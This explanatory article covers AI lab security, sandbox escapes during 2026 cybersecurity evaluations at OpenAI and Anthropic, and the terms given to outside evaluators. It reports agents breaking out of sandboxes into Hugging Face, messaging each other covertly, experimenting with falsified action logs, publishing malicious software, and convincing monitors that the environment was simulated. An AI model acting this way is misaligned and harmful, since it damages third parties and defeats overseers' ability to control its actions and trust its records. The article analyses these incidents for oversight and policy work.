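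Only intelligence agencies can check whether a thief has the weights. A source inside a foreign programme, or an intercepted message, might prove a theft that the lab's own records didn't show. Finding no sign of the weights would prove very little, and an agency that did find them might keep that secret to protect its source. Rosen wants the government to give labs access to classified threat assessments. This would at least let labs prepare for attacks they could not otherwise know about, but they would have to take the agencies' word that the assessments were complete.

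### Is SL5 possible?

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's best operations. No public evidence could have settled this, because the people who know what those operations can do are not allowed to describe them.

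Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful. Their draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Under the draft, labs would develop models on a network with no connection to the outside world. They would keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, in rooms built to a standard that American agencies use for secret intelligence. At least three people thanked in the draft had also advised RAND in 2024, so its optimism is not entirely independent of RAND's work.

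One of the draft's measures allows an unusually strong argument. A device at the edge of each enclave physically limits how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is ten kilobytes a second, sending them out takes

2 × 10¹² / 10⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than six years. The thief's skill does not appear in this calculation. It depends on assumptions that an engineer can inspect: that the device works, that there is no other way out of the building, and that the thief needs most of the file.

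The argument is much weaker for a model that serves the public. If a lab's servers together send customers 100 megabytes of answers a second, two terabytes go out in under six hours, and a thief who controlled the servers might hide pieces of the weights among the answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought a lab could use them without much inconvenience, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. RAND concluded that labs would need new kinds of hardware before they could offer a model to customers at SL5.

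The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anybody can reliably detect training data that an enemy has poisoned, and whether encrypted links between distant buildings would hold against a state. If they wouldn't, staff would have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Today's AI chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor for protection, and chipmakers generally leave physical attacks out of their threat models. New chip features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them now.

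Tighter security mostly slows a lab down. RAND's experts argued most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. Amodei called Anthropic's recent six-week delay a substantial postponement in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and put the American lead over China at six to 12 months. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, a six-week delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 23 percentage points. For a 12-month lead, the figure is about 12 points. This calculation leaves out any harm a thief might do with the model, which would favour waiting, and assumes the six weeks went entirely on security. But nobody can say whether the new measures lower the chance of theft by 23 points or by two.

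Even perfect protection for the weights would not guarantee that a lab keeps its lead, because a rival could steal the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 routes for such theft, and a person can pass on some of the methods in a brief conversation.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models and for the buildings and machines that hold them. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires signatories to state which attackers they intend to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. Signatories must then choose measures to stop those attackers, such as encrypting unreleased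 weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them. These requirements resemble SL3 more than SL5, although a developer that expects states to attack must plan for them too.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. It sets no minimum level of security, and developers can remove details that would help an attacker. A developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law therefore gives labs a reason to describe their controls truthfully and to promise little.

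Both sets of rules require labs to report some thefts. Signatories of the European code must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. In California, labs must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a model without the lab finding out and used it for its own research, neither set of rules would require the lab to tell anyone.

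## AI test environments that leaked, and the outsiders asked to investigate

Before releasing a model, an AI lab tests how well it can break into computers. To measure the model's full ability, the lab switches off the safeguards that would make it refuse and runs it in a sandbox, a set of computers that should have no connection to anything outside. The ratings reported in December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3 for keeping attackers away from model weights, but a sandbox has to contain a capable attacker that starts inside it. In July 2026 both companies discovered that their models had got out and entered other organisations' systems.

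### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps. OpenAI intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. They could install software only through an internal service that kept copies of public packages.

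Agents had been leaving each other messages on that service since May. They also found previously unknown flaws in it and used them to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues about the tests.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about other activity by agents inside OpenAI's own network, and on 20 July investigators connected that activity to the intrusion. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents had reached the internet 12 days earlier.

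The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the agents had been hacking for two months without anyone realising. But OpenAI's timeline shows that staff had noticed parts of the problem three times, which is more awkward for the company. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm that responders traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July, with agents still able to use the service. By the next day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw.

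### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

The instructions for each test described a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had misunderstood each other. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so neither company had noticed the mistake for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the incidents either.

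Staff found the fourth incident in August, while collecting records for an outside investigation. It was a break-in from January, recorded in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it designed the search.

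Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had said it believed everything was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Researchers reran the model from various points in that incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection that let Claude out therefore does not explain why it carried on.

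### Isolation defeated and isolation never set up

A simple check would have exposed Anthropic's problem: trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox. If the page had loaded, the sandbox was not isolated. Anthropic says the measures that could have prevented the incidents include checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them. A cryptographer or operating systems expert who read the plans might well have approved them, because the plans showed no internet connection. Internet access also has to be checked again before every run, since an unrelated change can open a route.

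OpenAI's sandbox might have passed that check, because its agents had to defeat the controls before they could get out. To find the flaws in advance, OpenAI would have needed a red team at least as good as the agents, attacking the package service from inside. OpenAI now recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to attack their defences continuously. This should find many flaws, but the best attacker for testing a new model's sandbox is often the model itself, which the lab can't safely run without a sandbox.

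The agents could exchange messages because OpenAI had given them the same login to a shared service, where they could leave notes without exploiting any flaw. A reviewer could have found this without attacking anything, by reading the design and checking what the supposedly separate agents had in common.

Irregular, an outside specialist, also supplied tests to OpenAI, which reported that a misconfiguration there had given its models internet access too. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a further incident during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute had connected the models to the internet on purpose, to make the conditions realistic. Checking the isolation would not have helped in that case. The institute needed to limit what the models could do online and have someone watch them.

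### Six days on site

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited three outsiders to study how its agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, and one for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts, which appeared to be experiments.

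The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid it. Larger questions were out of scope: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. METR had wanted a broader investigation. In a proposal described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it called for outsiders to trace such behaviour to its causes, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data.

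In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The August investigation could not have confirmed or refuted this allegation of a wider pattern.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit gave them a much fuller set of 1,196. To test how complete their records were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the messages. Outsiders who depend on a lab for data can use this method to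 estimate how much is missing if they have a second set of records to compare. Here both sets came from OpenAI, and the team could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records.

The investigators could not read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Anthropic found a similar problem when it tried new monitors on its own incidents. The monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

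METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version. The investigators could say whether important information was missing, and they wrote that, except where noted, the public version left out nothing important to their conclusions.

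The reviewers also admitted in a footnote that they worried their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this worry had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that a lab can influence what reviewers write even without a veto.

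### Who decides what the public learns

On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls and an independent outsider assess them, and report the results to a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable.

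State laws require little more. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the Hugging Face incident apparently did not meet the threshold for compulsory reporting in California, New York or Illinois. From 2028 Illinois will require outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not of whether the plan is any good. American AI evaluators have to negotiate their terms with the lab they are evaluating, whereas the Swiss government commissions the examiners of internet voting systems, and their reports are public.

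In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also think evaluators who work inside a lab should have no other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

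Anthropic's Dario Amodei said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that only evaluators new to the company needed its approval to publish. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

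The labs reasonably worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one company will carry its methods to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. But staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and few organisations can do this work, so a ban would leave labs with even fewer to choose from. The information a lab most wants to protect may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

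### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without permission, although Anthropic can require limited redactions. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is in this tier, according to appdated. The third tier adds access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* identifies METR as the evaluator in this tier, with six staff inside the company.

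OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes but considers well short of that promise. The three METR and Apollo agreements whose terms are best known differ in several ways:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
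|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Six days | Eight weeks for the four incidents, extendable | Four months |
| **Access** | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but not the main model | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI chooses which staff to make available |
| **Questions** | Seven, agreed in advance | METR's own assessment of risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice |
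| **Redaction** | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The other OpenAI agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

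Evaluators' funding varies too. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though it does accept free use of the models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, the sort of tie the open letter warns against. An unpaid evaluator still depends on the lab for access, which it may value more than a fee.

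Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The access may be similar, but a bank cannot choose its regulator or decline to renew the arrangement.

### Three dismissals

An outside evaluator also needs company employees who are willing to talk. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the investigators from METR and Redwood.

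OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation but gave no details.

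The researchers give a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak was told, with nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he had been accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Wang said the firings signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

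Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without the evidence from its investigation. OpenAI may have a legitimate reason to keep that evidence private, since publishing it could reveal the same sensitive information. Either way, employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but not what rule they broke, will probably tell evaluators less. Anthropic has told its staff that they may share confidential information with METR. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing equally clear rules.

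Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### Reading a favourable report

How much a favourable report should reassure a reader depends heavily on who chose what the evaluators examined. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab has one serious problem, which could be in any of ten areas, and that evaluators who examine the right area find it 80% of the time. If they examine all ten areas and find nothing, the chance that the problem exists falls to about 17%. If they examine five areas picked at random and find nothing, it falls only to about 38%. If the lab knows where the problem is and offers them five other areas, the chance stays at 50%.

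Even an honest lab may keep outsiders away from its newest systems because those are the most secret, and they may also be the most dangerous. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an assessment is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. Such control is a good reason to discount a clean result, but not an unfavourable one. OpenAI set narrow limits on the August investigation, and the investigators still published findings that embarrassed it. Limits on scope are also less suspicious when the lab picks an obvious place to look, such as its largest training run, and lets the evaluators decide how to search it.

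Even evaluators with complete freedom can report only on the conditions they tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from such results. Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release tests that its models would behave so badly. When it later recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the experiment cannot show what they would do on the real internet.

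Readers also need to know about reports that are never published. If a lab must approve publication, as Anthropic must for first-tier evaluators, three favourable reports could be the only three written or the best three of ten. Medical journals addressed a similar problem by requiring researchers to register clinical trials before starting them. Labs could likewise announce every review on the day it begins, along with its questions and limits. OpenAI and Apollo have already done much of this. Apollo has promised two reports, so readers can check whether both appear and what OpenAI declined to confirm.
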